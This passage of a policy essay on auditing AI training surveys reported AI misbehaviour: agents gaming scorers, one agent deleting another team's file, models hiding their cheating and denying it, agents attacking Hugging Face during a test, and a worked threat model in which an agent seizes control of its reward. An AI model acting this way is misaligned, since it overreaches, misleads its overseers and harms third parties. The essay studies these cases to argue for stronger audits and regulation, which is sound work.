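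The researchers found the cheating by having a second model read the first one's written reasoning, where the plan to cheat was often explicit. They saw the cheating spread during training with a grader that rewarded it, which is good evidence that the grader caused it.

### Cheating rates in finished models

Outsiders usually have to test a model after training has ended. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results and explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store,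 deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
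| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. But the gap between 4% and 50% is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, so it has a milder form of platform auditors' conflict of interest.

These rates alone do not show that training caused the cheating. A model may cheat because a flawed grader rewarded it, because it learned from human text that people take shortcuts, or because something in the test prompted it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that a model's situation can strongly affect how often it cheats. In experiments with six frontier models, agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted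 cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Both groups used the same models, so training can't explain the difference in cheating rates, though it may explain why the models were so easily influenced.

The instructions given to a model also affect how often it cheats. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Cheating fell from 33.0% under the ordinary instructions to 8.5% under the strictest warning, although it rose in four models.

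Establishing the cause would require an ablation study, training one copy of the model with the flawed grader and another with a repaired one. Only a developer, or an auditor with a developer's help, can do that with a frontier model.

### A proposal to forbid some agents

Some researchers think tests could never be enough for the most capable agents. In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should forbid developers to build some of these agents. They are concerned with long-term planning agents, which they define as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer the plan they expect to better serve a goal over a long time horizon. RL agents with long horizons are the main example.

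Their argument starts from the fact that people can withhold an agent's reward. A sufficiently capable agent could earn more by taking control of whatever produces the reward and stopping people from interfering. In an invented example, an agent earns 0.9 points per step by following instructions, because its operators sometimes withhold reward. If it spends 50 steps taking control, it earns nothing during those steps and 1 point per step afterwards. Over $T$ steps, taking control pays when

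$$T-50>0.9\,T,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad T>500$$

An agent that plans 100 steps ahead would follow instructions, but one that plans 1,000 steps ahead would not. A more capable agent might need only five steps to take control, which would lower the threshold to 50 steps.

Cohen and colleagues argue that testing can't settle whether an agent would do this. If the agent has a real opportunity to escape control during the test, the test itself is dangerous. If it has no such opportunity and can tell, its good behaviour proves little, just as passing laboratory emissions tests proved little about Volkswagen's diesels. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) gives this worry some support. Models were asked to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model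 scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then.

Cohen and colleagues propose that regulators list dangerous capabilities, estimate the resources needed to train an agent that might have them, and ban long-term planning agents trained with at least that many resources. Because a large pretrained model could be turned into such an agent with relatively little further training, developers would also have to report on those models. They would disclose each model's inputs and outputs, how they collected its data, its training objectives and its behaviour in tests, but not its weights (the numbers that make up the model). They would also report which machines store the model and where they are.

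Critics can reasonably object that "long-term" is hard to define in law. If a regulator capped the horizon at 1,000 steps, that might cover a few minutes when a step is a keystroke, and years when a step is a day's work. A developer can also train an agent on short tasks and then have it work through a long series of them. The training would stay within the cap, but the agent might have learned to plan well beyond it.

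Enforcement is at least as difficult. A limit based on computing power becomes outdated as methods improve. If the amount needed for a given capability halves every year, today's limit will be eight times too high in three years. A national ban would not bind foreign developers, and it would forbid some useful, harmless agents. Cohen and colleagues could reply that a rough limit is better than a test that can't work, and this is convincing if such agents are as dangerous as they fear. But nobody knows how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous, so the ban is hard to justify for any particular model. The reporting duties don't depend on knowing this, because a regulator could use information about a model's training objectives even if the ban never became law.

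### Access for the US government

The US government has concentrated on what models can do. The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any licensing requirement and does not mention rewards or graders.

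The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models, and officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Late testing makes sense for measuring capabilities, since an early version may behave differently, but it means reviewers see the model after the RL is largely complete, when a flaw in a grader would be hard to correct.

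Critics think the framework is voluntary only in name. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and got permission for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that together these steps amount to licensing without a statute or public rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in *Lawfare*, makes the same charge and adds that outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers. Conner wrote both articles, so they count as one opinion, but FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June.

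"Licensing" fairly describes the effect, because the government suspended one company's models and set conditions on another's. But an ordinary licensing authority, such as California's DMV, has a legal mandate and publishes its rules, so a company knows what it must do to keep its permit. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) makes the opposite complaint about the order, that it created the basis for a workable system but did not make it mandatory.

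### The White House accord

The other federal instrument is an accord that six companies signed in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. It originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

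The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies hire their own auditors, as platforms do under the DSA. An auditor could ask to see graders and training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practises), but committing to hire an auditor doesn't oblige a company to show them. Since the companies will write the standards for their own controls, an auditor who only checks whether they meet those standards would repeat PwC's mistake at Facebook.

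### California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. This total includes operations used for reinforcement learning, which is the law's only mention of the technique. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. When these larger developers release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

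SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model learning to cheat on coding tests during training would rarely qualify. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

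New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble California's SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new state office will oversee them. Like SB 53, the act leaves the choice of reward to developers, who can choose to discuss it in their published frameworks.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained their models, including the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request this documentation. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. For the most capable models, the code calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. It also calls for evaluation teams to have access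 that can include a model's internal activity and relevant training data. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for general-purpose models since August 2026.

The duty to document the objective covers the reward, but a company could probably meet it with a general description. For example, "We optimise for human preferences and for passing automated tests" would have been true of a model trained with OpenAI's faulty grader. To find the fault, the AI Office would have to ask how often the tests accepted incorrect work.

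| Instrument | Status, early December 2026 | Does it reach rewards, graders and environments? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US access before release | Voluntary on paper | No; nearly finished models only |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Possibly, if the auditor asks and the company agrees |
| California, SB 53 | In force | No; risk frameworks, finished models and incidents |
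| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | No; much the same as SB 53 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | The objective, on paper; graders and environments only through further requests |

### What auditors find with more access

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. They then asked four teams, who didn't know about this objective, to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

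With only four teams, there would be a one-in-four chance that the one team that failed was the team with the least access, even if access made no difference. The researchers had also planted the objective partly through documents in the training data, so a team that searched the data could find strong clues. If a model picked up a bad habit from a faulty grader, there might be no such documents, and the auditor would need the training transcripts and the grader's code instead.

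Baker and colleagues' monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the model's reasoning, but only 60% when it saw just the model's actions. But when the researchers changed the reward to penalize reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model kept cheating and stopped revealing its intention. Reasoning is therefore most useful for oversight when developers keep it out of the reward, and an auditor should check that they have done so.

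Neither asking a model whether it cheated nor checking its pass rate is an adequate substitute for reading its transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The models that Kouremetis tested passed 41.5% of their tasks on average, but a review of every transcript found cheating in 37.1% of the passes, leaving 26.1% of tasks solved without cheating. Earlier reviews of a similar benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of all transcripts and 3.4% of successful ones. The reviews covered different models and counted cheating differently, so closer reading explains only part of the gap, but anyone who relied on the earlier figures would have badly overestimated what the newer models could do.

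In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers examined the incident. OpenAI first invited them for two days. They asked how the company had compiled the data it showed them, and pointed out that it was incomplete. OpenAI let them return twice, for six days in total, and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

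From the transcripts, the researchers concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal its answers. But OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, and earlier incidents from training were outside the scope. The researchers therefore couldn't establish whether a flawed grader had taught the agents to be so interested in scorers.

The auditors whom the six companies hire this month could start with a modest request for 300 randomly chosen training transcripts that earned a high reward, along with the code of the graders that scored them. If 1% of all such transcripts contain cheating and the auditors recognise 95% of those cases, they have a 94% chance of finding at least one. If they can see only the model's actions and recognise 60% of cases, the chance falls to 84%. One case would be enough to show that a grader needs repair,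 which the company could make before training the next model.
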